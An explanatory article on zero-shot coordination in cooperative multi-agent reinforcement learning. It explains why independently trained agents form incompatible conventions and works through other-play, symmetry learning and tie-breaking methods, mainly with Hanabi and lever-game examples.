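# Other-play and off-belief learning: can training give independent agents the same conventions?

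## Why agents trained separately fail to understand each other

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In its cooperative form, all the agents receive the same reward, so none gains by misleading another. Agents that train together often work very well with each other but poorly with anyone else, because they settle on signals and habits that outsiders don't know. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve left or right to avoid a collision. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

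Researchers at Facebook AI Research published two training methods meant to prevent such failures, other-play in 2020 and off-belief learning in 2021. Both aim to make every training run end in the same behaviour, wherever it starts. Researchers still dispute how far that agreement extends, and whether the shared behaviour follows from the task or from the designer's choice of method.

### What an agent knows and what it has to guess

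The standard model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent i receives an observation that shows only part of the task's current state, and chooses an action. The actions together set the probabilities of the next state and produce a reward that all the agents share. Agent i's history, written τⁱ, is everything it has seen and done so far. A policy πⁱ gives the probability of each action after each history, and a joint policy π consists of one policy for each agent. The expected return of a joint policy, J(π), is the average total reward the agents earn when they all follow it.

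An agent can't see the whole state, so it needs a belief about the hidden part, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state given its history. The rules of the task are not enough to work out that belief. When a partner makes a move, the agent has to infer in which hidden states the partner would have made it, and that depends on the partner's policy. The value of playing on from a given history is therefore not well defined until one specifies which policy led to it, as *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) points out. Two agents can watch the same move under the same rules and draw opposite conclusions if their training partners made it for different reasons.

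### Self-play, cross-play and the matrix

Agents are usually trained by self-play, in which one learning process controls every player and adjusts the joint policy to raise J(π). Each run starts from random numbers determined by a single number called the seed, so two seeds give two independent runs of the same code. When several joint policies are equally good, self-play doesn't favor any of them, and which one a run learns depends on chance.

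Hu and colleagues built a small game that shows the problem. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, neither of which affects the score. She can also remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which loses 5 points, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can then guess the animal, for +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for 0.5. In all ten self-play runs, the agents used the light as a code and scored 10 with their training partners, but "on" meant dog in some runs and cat in others.

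A cross-play matrix lays out what happens when the runs mix. Each row takes its Alice from one run and each column takes its Bob from one run. For four runs, two with each code, it looks like this:

| | Bob, run 1 (on = cat) | Bob, run 2 (on = dog) | Bob, run 3 (on = cat) | Bob, run 4 (on = dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice, run 1** | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| **Alice, run 2** | −10 | +10 | −10 | +10 |
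| **Alice, run 3** | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| **Alice, run 4** | −10 | +10 | −10 | +10 |

The diagonal holds the games in which both agents come from the same run, and its mean is the self-play score, SP. The mean of all the other entries is the cross-play score, XP. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the two averages this way, with S entries for SP and S(S − 1) for XP when there are S runs. Here SP is 10. Four of the twelve off-diagonal entries are +10 and eight are −10, so XP is about −3.3. With many runs split evenly between the codes, XP would approach zero.

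Removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any Bob who guesses what he sees, so a team that does this has an SP of 5 and an XP of 5. Self-play will never learn this policy, because using the light earns twice as much for a pair that shares the code, but it is much better between strangers. Researchers often report the gap between SP and XP, since a large gap is a sign of arbitrary habits. XP itself also has to be high, because the gap would be zero even if every Alice ended the game for 1 point.

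### Hanabi, and a hint that carries two messages

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees their partner's hand but not their own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

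On each turn a player does one of three things:

- *Hint.* The player spends one of the team's eight hint tokens and names a colour or a rank. This points out every card in the partner's hand that matches, and at least one card must match.
- *Play.* The player puts down a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, it stays. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.
- *Discard.* The player throws a card away and the team recovers a hint token. Completing a stack also recovers one.

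The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has had one last turn. Each card on the stacks is worth one point, for a maximum of 25. Under the published rules, which Bard and colleagues follow, a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Some experiments let the team keep its points instead, including the test with human players in the original other-play paper. This makes a large difference when partners misread each other, so scores under the two rules are not comparable.

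Suppose that early in a game, before anyone has played a card, Alice tells Bob "this card is green". This is grounded information, because the rules guarantee that the card is green, whatever Alice had in mind. If Bob sees no green cards in Alice's hand, his card is equally likely to be any of the ten green ones, and three of those are 1s. If he played it knowing only its colour, he would lose a life seven times in ten. But if the two have a habit of naming a card's colour only when the card can be played, Bob also learns from the hint that he can play it safely.

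The extra meaning is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition, in which a convention is a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem where there were alternatives. "Green" could just as well have meant "keep this one". Players need such meanings to get top scores. Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play.

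Agents trained by self-play readily develop conventions, but these differ from run to run. In one of Bard and colleagues' runs, a colour hint meant that the partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard. In another, the choice of colour indicated which card the partner should play. When agents from these two runs play together, they discard cards they should keep or play cards that fail. Agents that score above 20 with partners from their own run can score almost zero with partners from another.

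### Zero-shot coordination

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned this failure into a research problem. Several AI designers each build an agent, and the agents must cooperate on tasks that nobody knows in advance, as self-driving cars from different firms must on the road. The designers can't coordinate on the policies, but they can agree beforehand on a learning rule, a general procedure that produces a policy for any task. The problem is which rule they should choose. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, still state the problem this way.

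In the formal version, each designer runs the rule alone, obtains a joint policy for all the seats, and keeps only the agent for one seat. These agents then play together once, with no practice. The designers also have no shared names for the actions and observations, so they could not agree on "pull lever 3".

If designers could agree on a seed as well as a rule, they would solve the problem trivially, because they would all get the same arbitrary convention. Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed that designers may share high-level ideas for an algorithm but no seeds, parameters or code, though they conceded that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. In nearly all experiments, one team writes one program, trains it from several seeds and uses XP between the resulting agents as a stand-in for XP between agents from separate designers.

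Ad hoc teamwork is an older problem that resembles zero-shot coordination. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes it as designing a single agent that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, without prior coordination or control over their behavior. The teammates may be of any kind, including people and agents that were never built to work with strangers, and the agent may have to study them during play. The survey classes zero-shot coordination as a special case in which all the agents have identical rewards. The other-play paper instead distinguishes the two problems by the agent's partners, because a zero-shot agent needs to work only with partners that were also designed to work with strangers.

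A game from the same paper shows how that restriction changes the right answer. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents always choose one of the nine, but which one varies between training runs. An ad hoc agent trained to do well with such partners can only pick among the nine at random, as Treutlein and colleagues note, and scores about 0.11 on average. If both designers are training for unfamiliar partners, both agents can pull the 0.9 lever and score 0.9 every time, though the same choice would score nothing with a self-play partner.

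*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that zero-shot coordination originally required partners trained with the same algorithm, while more recent work also includes partners trained by other methods and human players. A high score in zero-shot coordination can therefore mean success with partners trained the same way or with other kinds of partners, which are very different achievements.

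### Seed-independent, grounded, canonical

A policy can be seed-independent, grounded or canonical, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. It is *seed-independent* if every run of one method reaches it. It is *grounded* if it relies only on what the rules guarantee, without interpreting why the partner acted as it did. It is *canonical* if the task itself singles it out, so that different reasonable methods would also reach it. Even if every run of a method ends in the same policy, then, that policy may not be the natural way to do the task.

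Agents trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds can learn the same convention. Bard and colleagues trained several runs of Rainbow, a learning algorithm, on Hanabi, and all the runs they inspected used rank hints, typically to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. The rules don't give rank hints this meaning, and agents trained with a different algorithm in the same study learned other conventions. Bard and colleagues suspect that the Rainbow runs agreed because of features of the agent, which remembered only the last action and probably began learning from similar estimates in every run.

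*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five without communicating. One training run produces players that always pick green, and another produces players that always pick purple. If the players choose at the same moment, they have no earlier move to interpret, but players from different runs still fail to match. As Hu and colleagues point out, off-belief learning applied directly to a one-step game with simultaneous moves is identical to self-play and can end in any of the matching choices. They propose converting the game into one where the players move in turn and the second player cannot see the first move, though the order the designer picks may change the resulting policy.

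A clear example of a convention that is only canonical is harder to find, because calling a convention canonical is a claim that also covers methods nobody has tried. The best candidate is the habit of taking a fresh hint to mean "play this card". Bard and colleagues observe that beginners do this in their first game of Hanabi. Fukushima and Puphal compared how often plays failed with the failure rate predicted from the literal content of the hints. For cards played straight after a colour hint, the failure rate was about 41 percentage points lower than predicted among human pairs and about 40 points lower among agents from a late stage of off-belief learning. This reading of the hint goes beyond the rules, so it is not grounded, and self-play runs do not reliably reach it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the people in the sample came from an online community that teaches its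 conventions, and a partner who merely tends to hint playable cards would also lower the failure rate.

A convention may feel natural, but this is weak evidence that it is canonical. Hayler and colleagues gave language models the cat-and-dog game. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, consistently switched the light on for the cat, after reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, described the opposite convention, in which a light means the dog, as "the natural convention".

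### Four ways to respond

Researchers have drawn four different conclusions from this. Hu and colleagues (2020) proposed other-play, which removes symmetries by training agents so that they gain nothing from a preference among options that differ only in their labels. Off-belief learning starts from grounded beliefs, with agents that interpret every past move as if the partner had made it at random, and then adds further meanings in controlled steps. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, argue that ordinary training can be enough if it includes a much larger bonus for acting randomly than is customary. The fourth conclusion is that some arbitrary choice remains and designers must settle it among themselves. It rests on Treutlein and colleagues' proof that other-play can leave several incompatible policies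 tied for best.

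## Other-play: keep only what survives relabelling

Red and blue are interchangeable under the rules of Hanabi, so one self-play run may settle on "red means play" and another on "blue means play". Hu and colleagues concluded that designers should train each agent for a partner who may have swapped names like these in any way the rules allow. The agents then keep only habits that still work when their partner uses different names.

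### Symmetries and the objective

The method assumes that each task comes with a set of symmetries, written Φ. A symmetry φ in this set gives every state, action and observation a new label, with no two sharing one, and leaves the task unchanged. That requires three things:

- The chance of moving from state φ(s) to state φ(s′) after action φ(a) equals the chance of moving from s to s′ after a.
- The rewards for the two moves are equal.
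- The chance of observing φ(o) in the relabelled situation equals the chance of observing o in the original one.

Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with its goal in the middle. If you flip the room top to bottom and swap the actions "up" and "down", the robot faces the same problem as before.

A symmetry also acts on policies. The policy φ(π) takes action φ(a) after history φ(τ) with the same probability that π takes action a after history τ. If π hints red in some position and φ swaps red with blue, then φ(π) hints blue in the recoloured position. Two players who both follow φ(π) get the same expected score as two players who both follow π.

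Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest J(π¹, π²). Other-play looks for the one with the highest value of

OP(π) = the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)), with φ drawn uniformly from Φ.

The first player keeps the original labels, while the second plays its part of the policy under a random relabelling. A private code earns its full reward only when the two players' labels happen to be compatible.

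### Why this measures play between strangers

The formula relabels only one player, although both designers' labels are arbitrary. Hu and colleagues prove that relabelling both would give the same value.

1. Apply one more symmetry, ψ, to both players at once. Because ψ leaves the task unchanged, J(π¹, φ(π²)) equals J(ψ(π¹), ψ(φ(π²))). This holds for every ψ, so it also holds on average when ψ is a second random draw from Φ.
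2. Fix ψ and let φ run through the whole of Φ. The combination "φ first, then ψ" also runs through the whole of Φ, meeting each symmetry exactly once. It is therefore a uniform random draw too, whatever ψ was, and we can replace it with an independent symmetry χ.

The remaining expression is the average of J(ψ(π¹), χ(π²)) over independent draws of ψ and χ. This is the return when each player picks a random relabelling of their part before the game and keeps it throughout. In the paper's notation, OP(π) equals J(π_Φ), where π_Φ is the pair of uniform mixtures of relabelled policies.

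Designers with no shared labels are in this position. Their learning rule is as likely to produce φ(π) as π, so each designer in effect brings a random relabelling to the game. Two such agents earn J(π_Φ) on average, and other-play picks the π that maximises this average. Hu and colleagues conclude that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other equilibrium pair of learning rules earns more. Their argument assumes that a single policy maximises J(π_Φ), which Treutlein and colleagues showed can be false.

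### The lever game

In the ten-lever game, the nine levers that are worth 1 point are interchangeable, so Φ contains all 362,880 ways of reordering them. Only one lever is worth 0.9, so every symmetry leaves it in place.

The policy "always pull lever 3", where lever 3 is one of the nine levers worth 1, scores 1 in self-play. In other-play, each player gets a randomly relabelled version of the policy, which is equally likely to pull any of the nine. Two players therefore match with probability 1/9, and the policy scores about 0.11. Relabelling doesn't change "always pull the 0.9 lever", so that policy scores 0.9 in both. If both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise pull one of the nine, the other-play score is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest at p = 1.

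The same formula has a second, much lower peak at p = 0. If a partner pulls the 0.9 lever less than about 11% of the time, a player does better by choosing among the other nine, so a learning process could in principle get stuck there. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with 30 seeds, the other-play agents settled on the 0.9 lever, both in training and with partners from other runs.

Other-play can only use differences that the task contains. If all ten levers were worth 1 point, every policy would have the same other-play value, 0.1. Benintendi and colleagues tested such a case with their five-card matching game, in which both the colours and the positions of the cards are interchangeable. Other-play agents matched no more often than chance, even with partners from their own run. The researchers then let each agent see where its partner's neural network directed its visual attention, and trained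 the agents to focus on the same card. Agents from different runs then matched 82% of the time. They settled on a card during the game, using a signal that the original task did not offer.

### Two players, two views of the same game

Other-play adds a relabelling step to an existing self-play algorithm. At the start of each episode, the program draws a separate random symmetry of the game for each agent. It uses this symmetry to relabel everything the agent observes, and translates the agent's actions back before they take effect. The underlying game doesn't change. Hu and colleagues compare this to domain randomisation, in which engineers vary irrelevant features during training, such as the camera angle for an object detector, so that the system doesn't depend on them.

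In Hanabi the symmetries are the 120 ways of permuting the five colours. Ranks are not interchangeable, because the stacks must go up from 1 to 5. Suppose that in one episode Alice's view swaps red with blue and Bob's view swaps red with green. Alice sees a blue card as red and hints "red", which Bob receives as "blue". In the next episode the same hint may reach him as "yellow". Over many episodes, Alice's "red" reaches Bob as each of the five colours equally often, so they can never learn that red means "play" and blue means "discard".

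The two draws must be separate. If both agents received the same permutation, Alice's "red" would always be Bob's "red" and the code would work as before.

After the translation, Bob still learns which of his cards the hint picks out and whether Alice named a colour or a rank. Relations between colours also survive, because the program recolours everything in a player's view in the same way. For example, if the hinted card matches the colour of the tallest stack on the table, it matches in both views.

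### Hanabi in 2020

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on top of the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a self-play method that had the best Hanabi results among learning agents at the time. They also tested it on a version of SAD with an auxiliary task, which trained the network to predict whether each card in the agent's own hand was playable, discardable or unknown. For each method they trained 12 agents, with three seeds for each of four network designs. The designs had one or two ordinary layers before the memory layers, with or without a connection that bypassed the memory. Every pair played 10,000 games.

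| Method | SP | XP | XP without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Self-play scores hardly moved, so agents in Hanabi could give up their colour codes while losing almost no points. Other-play alone raised cross-play scores by nearly 13 points. The auxiliary task alone raised them slightly more, even though it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the task pushing agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions. An earlier team designed the task specifically for Hanabi, so it is not a general rule that designers could agree on for unknown games. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task raised the cross-play score by about 4.4 points, to the best-known figure of 22.07. The combined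 method also produced an agent that did better with human partners than a self-play agent did.

The averages combine network designs that performed differently. Other-play agents with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but as the networks grew more complicated, the agents developed different strategies and scored lower in cross-play. Since the colour symmetries were the same for every design, the simpler networks probably helped agents agree by leaving them fewer strategies to choose from, a limit that did not come from other-play.

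When other-play agents failed, they tended to fail completely. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) found that mixed pairs of the 12 agents that had averaged 15.32 lost all three lives in 30.8% of their games. Those games score zero, so the rest must have averaged about 22, not far below the self-play level.

Hu and colleagues had tried other approaches first. In one, they trained a chain of agents, each to play well with the one before, starting from an agent that moved at random. Cross-play scores never rose above 7 points in ten levels. In another, they trained two separate populations of four agents, mixing partners within each population. Agents from different populations scored about 20 points together because they seldom gave colour hints. The two populations used those hints in very different ways, and each still treated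 some colours differently from others. Agents can therefore score well in cross-play by avoiding the part of the game where they disagree.

### What gets through

The worst-matched of the SAD agents trained with other-play took any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The rules of Hanabi don't give colour hints this meaning, and a stranger could not guess it. But permuting the colours doesn't change the convention, because it doesn't depend on which colour is hinted. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of other-play allows such secret conventions.

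If a policy stays the same under every symmetry, then φ(π²) is π², and the other-play value equals the self-play value. So training does not penalise the "fifth card" convention, or one in which any colour hint means "keep this card", which is close to what the best agent from the same method did. Relabelling changes neither convention, but a player who follows one will misread a player who follows the other. Other-play removes the choice between red and blue but does not settle what a colour hint means. Treutlein and colleagues therefore suspect that the gap of more than 8 points between SP and XP is a fault of the method and that better optimisation would not close it.

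### If nobody has a list of symmetries

Other-play needs Φ as an input. Φ is easy to write down for Hanabi, but for most tasks nobody has such a list, and Hu and colleagues left finding one to future work. Forkel and colleagues call this the method's big drawback. Checking every possible relabelling takes too much computation for large tasks. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) note in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* that finding the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

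An incomplete list of relabellings can greatly reduce XP. OvercookedV2 is a cooperative cooking game in which, on some maps, only one player sees the recipe. Its creators tested other-play by swapping the two ingredients at random, and reported an XP of 47. Benintendi and colleagues used the same swap and reached 116.8. Their only change was to replace the agents' fixed-coordinate view of the kitchen with one centred on the agent. With the original view, agents formed extra conventions tied to particular places in the kitchen, which swapping ingredients did not prevent. Even the improved score was not clearly better than the 104.2 from ordinary training, which had a wide margin of error.

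**Building the symmetry into the network.** A related weakness of other-play is that training an agent on many recoloured games doesn't guarantee that it fully learns they are equivalent. Muglich and colleagues' 2022 paper addresses this by making the policy symmetry-equivariant by construction, so that recolouring what the agent sees always recolours what it does in the same way.

The tool for this, the symmetrizer, takes any trained network ψ and a group G of symmetries. A group here is a set of relabellings that contains the inverse of each member and every combination of its members. For an input x, the symmetrizer computes

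S(ψ)(x) = the average over g in G of g⁻¹ψ(gx).

The program runs the network on every recoloured version of the current position, translates each output back into the original colours and averages the results. Recolouring the position beforehand only changes the order of the versions, so the average changes only by the same recolouring. The procedure leaves a network unchanged if it was already equivariant. The program also averages the network's memory, since Hanabi agents must keep track of the whole game.

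Muglich and colleagues replaced the full set of 120 permutations with two small groups, one of five permutations and one that adds five more. Averaging over the larger group, with no further training, raised the XP of the original other-play agents from 15.32 to 16.48. It also raised the XP of agents that had never trained with relabelling, from 2.52 to 3.61 for SAD agents and from 10.53 to 13.62 for agents trained by independent Q-learning, a simpler method. New agents that trained with only the ten permutations and then went through the symmetrizer scored 16.08 and lost all their lives in 19.7% of games.

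The improvement proves that the original other-play agents were not fully equivariant, since the symmetrizer would not have changed them if they were. But it closed only about 1 point of the 8.6-point gap between their SP and XP scores. Averaging is also risky, because if a network behaves very differently in each recolouring, the average of its answers is close to random play. The symmetrizer still needs a correct list of symmetries, though the Hanabi results show that part of the list can help.

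**Finding symmetries from trained agents.** Bullard and colleagues had already proposed a way to do without the list of symmetries. Designers don't need every symmetry of a task, only those that lead separate runs to incompatible policies, and the algorithm finds these by comparing runs. It trains several teams by self-play and, for each pair of teams, searches for a relabelling that turns one team's policy into the other's. It then retrains with other-play, using the relabellings it found, and repeats until XP matches SP.

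The researchers tested the algorithm on a game in which a sender must tell a receiver which of five goals it has, using only its movements. Movements use energy, and some goals are more common than others, so agents can arrive at a sensible code without prior agreement by using the movement that takes the least energy for the most common goal, and so on. In the harder version, 16 of the 17 movements fall into four sets, with equal energy use within each set, and self-play teams pick arbitrarily within a set. Self-play had an XP of 0.24, worse than the 0.44 a receiver would get by always guessing the most common goal. Other-play reached 0.93 when given the true symmetries, and the new algorithm matched it without them. When all goals were equally common, or when movements used no energy, performance collapsed because the agents had no shared basis for choosing a code. The researchers also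 warn that the algorithm may learn false symmetries if the first teams are poor.

**Symmetries of the score.** In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) changed what counts as a symmetry. Other-play works with any group of relabellings, and they asked which group a designer should want. If the group contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, other-play is just self-play. An agent trained with every possible way of exchanging one policy for another must prepare for mostly incompetent partners, and it learns to play with someone who moves at random. A useful group produces partners who differ from one another but still play well.

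They propose keeping any relabelling that turns the best self-play policies into equally good self-play policies. The relabelling may change how the game unfolds, as long as the final score stays the same. In their smallest example, two players can match on action 0 or on action 1. The two matches lead to different routes through the game, so swapping the actions is not a symmetry of the task. But both routes give the same total return, so the swap is an expected return symmetry. Every true symmetry also qualifies, so the new group is at least as large as the old one.

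The definition covers only policies that try every action at least occasionally and choose better actions more often. Without this condition, a relabelling could do anything in situations that good players never reach, and the score wouldn't change.

To find such relabellings in Hanabi, five simulated designers worked separately, with their own seeds and no prior knowledge of the game's symmetries. Each designer first trained six self-play policies and froze them. The designer then picked a random swap of two actions and trained a small network to relabel the observations to match, so that the frozen policies still scored well under the new labels. Each designer tried 64 swaps, with 2.25 billion steps of play for each swap, then kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score and used them for other-play. The underlying algorithm was independent PPO, a standard method in which each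 agent improves its own policy in small steps.

| Training | SP | XP | Median XP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| With other-play, 120 true symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| With other-play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The agents in the middle row, trained with the original method, had the complete list of colour permutations and still lost 15 points when they met strangers. Most of that loss must come from conventions that treat all colours alike, such as the one about the fifth card. Leftover colour codes can't explain much of it, because putting the agents through a symmetrizer for the true symmetries raised the median only to 8.70. The learned relabellings can also swap actions that the rules treat differently, so agents trained with them prepare for a wider range of competent partners.

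Results in OvercookedV2 were much weaker. On a different map from the one Benintendi and colleagues used, learned symmetries raised XP from 6.74 to 15.8, but SP fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between the two closed mostly because the agents played worse with their own partners.

With learned symmetries, agreement between designers also depends on more than the game's rules. Any designer who studies the rules of Hanabi can check that permuting the colours is a symmetry, but the expected return symmetries a designer finds in practice depend on which policies were in the pool. Muglich and colleagues say that the method's success depends heavily on this. Forkel and colleagues add that the learned relabellings are only approximate and that the search may miss some true ones. A free choice of group would also let arbitrary conventions back in. A designer could take a favourite policy and choose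 the group of all exchanges that leave it unchanged, and other-play would then return that policy. Muglich and colleagues rule this out by requiring designers to settle on a general rule before they know the task. Their own rule meets that requirement, but all five simulated designers ran the same code, so the experiment doesn't show whether building the pool differently would lead to the same conventions.

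Relabelling actions and observations cannot resolve every tie between equally good policies. In another of their tests, two players choose among three levers, twice, and score a point each time they match. After the first round, each player sees what the other chose. The best policy under other-play is to choose at random, then repeat the choice after a match or move to the lever neither player chose after a miss, which earns 4/3 points on average. All five simulated designers recovered exactly the six true symmetries of this game. Other-play fails with two levers because a pair that has just matched can do equally well by both staying or both switching, and no renaming of the levers turns one strategy into the other.

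## The objection that other-play still needs a tie-break

Other-play can make independently trained agents compatible only if there is a single best policy for training to find, and Hu and colleagues assumed that there is. Treutlein and colleagues found a game with two levers in which two incompatible policies tie for best, so agents from different designers can fail to coordinate even when every designer applies the method correctly. They devised a way to break such ties and proved that no other shared algorithm does better, but they argued that it is not a satisfactory answer.

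### The label-free coordination game

Hu and colleagues had said only informally that designers share no labels. Treutlein and colleagues formalized this as a game whose players are the designers, one for each seat in the task. Each designer trains a policy on a copy of the task with randomly renumbered states, actions, observations and seats, so one designer's lever 1 may be another's lever 2. The policies are then translated back into the original labels, the agents play together once, and every designer receives the return.

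The label-free coordination problem is to find the one algorithm that gives the highest average return if every designer uses it. The problem rules out labels, which people usually rely on to coordinate. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two friends who have lost each other in New York must guess where to meet, and they can find each other by both going to a well-known landmark. Hu and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as the same kind of problem without shared outside features such as landmarks.

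The renumbering can also swap the seats if the players' positions are interchangeable, which the original version of other-play did not include. Allowing these swaps changes which policies are good. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They earn 1 if they choose differently, lose ½ if both choose A, and lose 1 if both choose B. The plan "player 1 takes A, player 2 takes B" would earn 1, but designers who can't tell the seats apart don't know who is player 1. If each agent independently picks one of the two parts with equal probability, the pair earns only 1/8 on average. The average rises to 1/7 if each agent chooses A with probability 4/7.

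In an ordinary Dec-POMDP, at least one of the best joint policies is deterministic. Here the best policy has to be randomized, so this form of other-play cannot be reduced to self-play on a modified version of the task. Treutlein and colleagues therefore trained with a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly and can converge to a randomized policy.

### Repeat or switch

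The tie appears in a game with two players, two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

The levers are interchangeable, so in round one the players can only pull at random, and they match half the time. If they miss, neither has a special role, so both must repeat their own lever with the same probability, p. They match in round two only if exactly one of them repeats, which has probability 2p(1 − p). That is at most one half, so after a miss their expected score in round two is at most 0.

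After a match they have a shared reference point, the lever they both pulled. They can both repeat it or both switch to the other one, and either plan guarantees a second match. The two plans therefore have the same expected return:

½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = 0.5

No policy has a higher other-play value. Relabelling can't separate the plans or merge them, because it applies to the whole game rather than to each round separately.

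If one agent repeats and its partner switches, every match in round one leads to a miss in round two:

½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = −0.5

When runs split evenly between the plans, half of all pairs of independently trained agents have mismatched plans, and the average return is 0. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, 320 runs split 50.94% to 49.06%.

With ten levers there is no such tie. After a match, nine other levers remain and the players have no way to coordinate on one of them, so repeating is the single best plan.

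Economists had met the same difficulty decades earlier. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied players who face the same coordination game repeatedly and use past successes as precedents. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, objected that players can't infer from a success how to continue. Two players stay coordinated forever if both repeat their actions or if both alternate. But one may expect repetition while the other expects alternation. A longer record of matches doesn't solve this in principle, because any finite record fits many patterns that continue differently. Goyal and Janssen concluded that players need an existing convention before they can learn a new one.

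Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, studied repeated games in which the players must end up in different roles. When their interests conflict slightly, there is often a single optimal convention, whereas players with identical interests face several equally good conventions and must coordinate on one of them. Agents in a Dec-POMDP share one reward, so they have no conflict of interest to narrow the choice.

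### Breaking the tie with a random score

Treutlein and colleagues' repair is for each designer to train several policies and choose among them with a rule that everyone shares. Sharing a training seed would not be enough. The designers' copies of the task have different labels, so the same seed produces different training data and may lead to a different policy. Their method, other-play with tie-breaking, has four steps:

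1. Train K policies with other-play, each from its own seed.
2. Play 2,048 games with each policy, randomly relabelling each player's part, and record the actions and rewards.
3. Rewrite the records without labels. The first lever to appear becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and a lever that appears again keeps its number. A pair that matches and repeats produces "0, 0" and then "0, 0", whichever lever it pulled. A pair that matches and switches produces "0, 0" and then "1, 1".
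4. Feed the records into a neural network with fixed random weights and average its outputs, counting the players in both orders. Keep the policy with the highest average.

The scoring network has random weights and is never trained, so its outputs are arbitrary. They are useful only because every designer uses the same weights and so gets the same ranking.

Treutlein and colleagues proved that designers who all use such a method earn the highest other-play value available in the task, and that no shared algorithm can earn more. The limit comes from the random labels. Averaged over all relabellings of the task, each agent follows a policy that relabelling doesn't change, and such a policy's return equals its other-play value. Tie-breaking reaches the limit because every designer keeps the same kind of policy. Shared use of tie-breaking is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no designer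 gains by changing algorithm alone.

The proof requires a scoring rule that ignores labels and never gives incompatible policies the same score. A random function somewhat more complex than the network in the experiments satisfies this with probability 1. The main condition is that only finitely many incompatible kinds of policy tie for best.

The researchers trained 320 policies in each of two small games and divided them into ten groups of 32, with each group representing one designer. They repeated the selection with 20 different scoring networks. The table gives the average cross-play score; K = 1 is other-play without a tie-break.

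| Policies per designer (K) | Two-stage lever game | Asymmetric lever game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| Best other-play value | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Tie-breaking fails when a designer's K policies don't include the kind that the network favours. In the two-stage game, a designer with two policies has the favoured kind with probability 3/4. That predicts an average score of 0.125, close to the measured 0.14. With eight policies, a designer lacks the favoured kind about once in 256 attempts. A game with many incompatible best policies would need many more runs, which could take a lot of computation if the game is as large as Hanabi.

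### An optimal answer to the wrong question

Only 4 of the 20 scoring networks favoured "repeat". Designers who used any of the other 16 and trained enough policies would all have ended up with agents that switch levers immediately after one has worked. Those agents still earn the full 0.5 with each other, so they are not flawed by the standard of the label-free problem.

Treutlein and colleagues took this as a reason to reject the standard. Designers who agree on a set of random weights have agreed on an arbitrary convention in advance, even though it contains no names for levers. Zero-shot coordination was meant to work without such agreements. They argued that if an optimal solution includes an arbitrary convention, the formal problem doesn't capture what researchers wanted.

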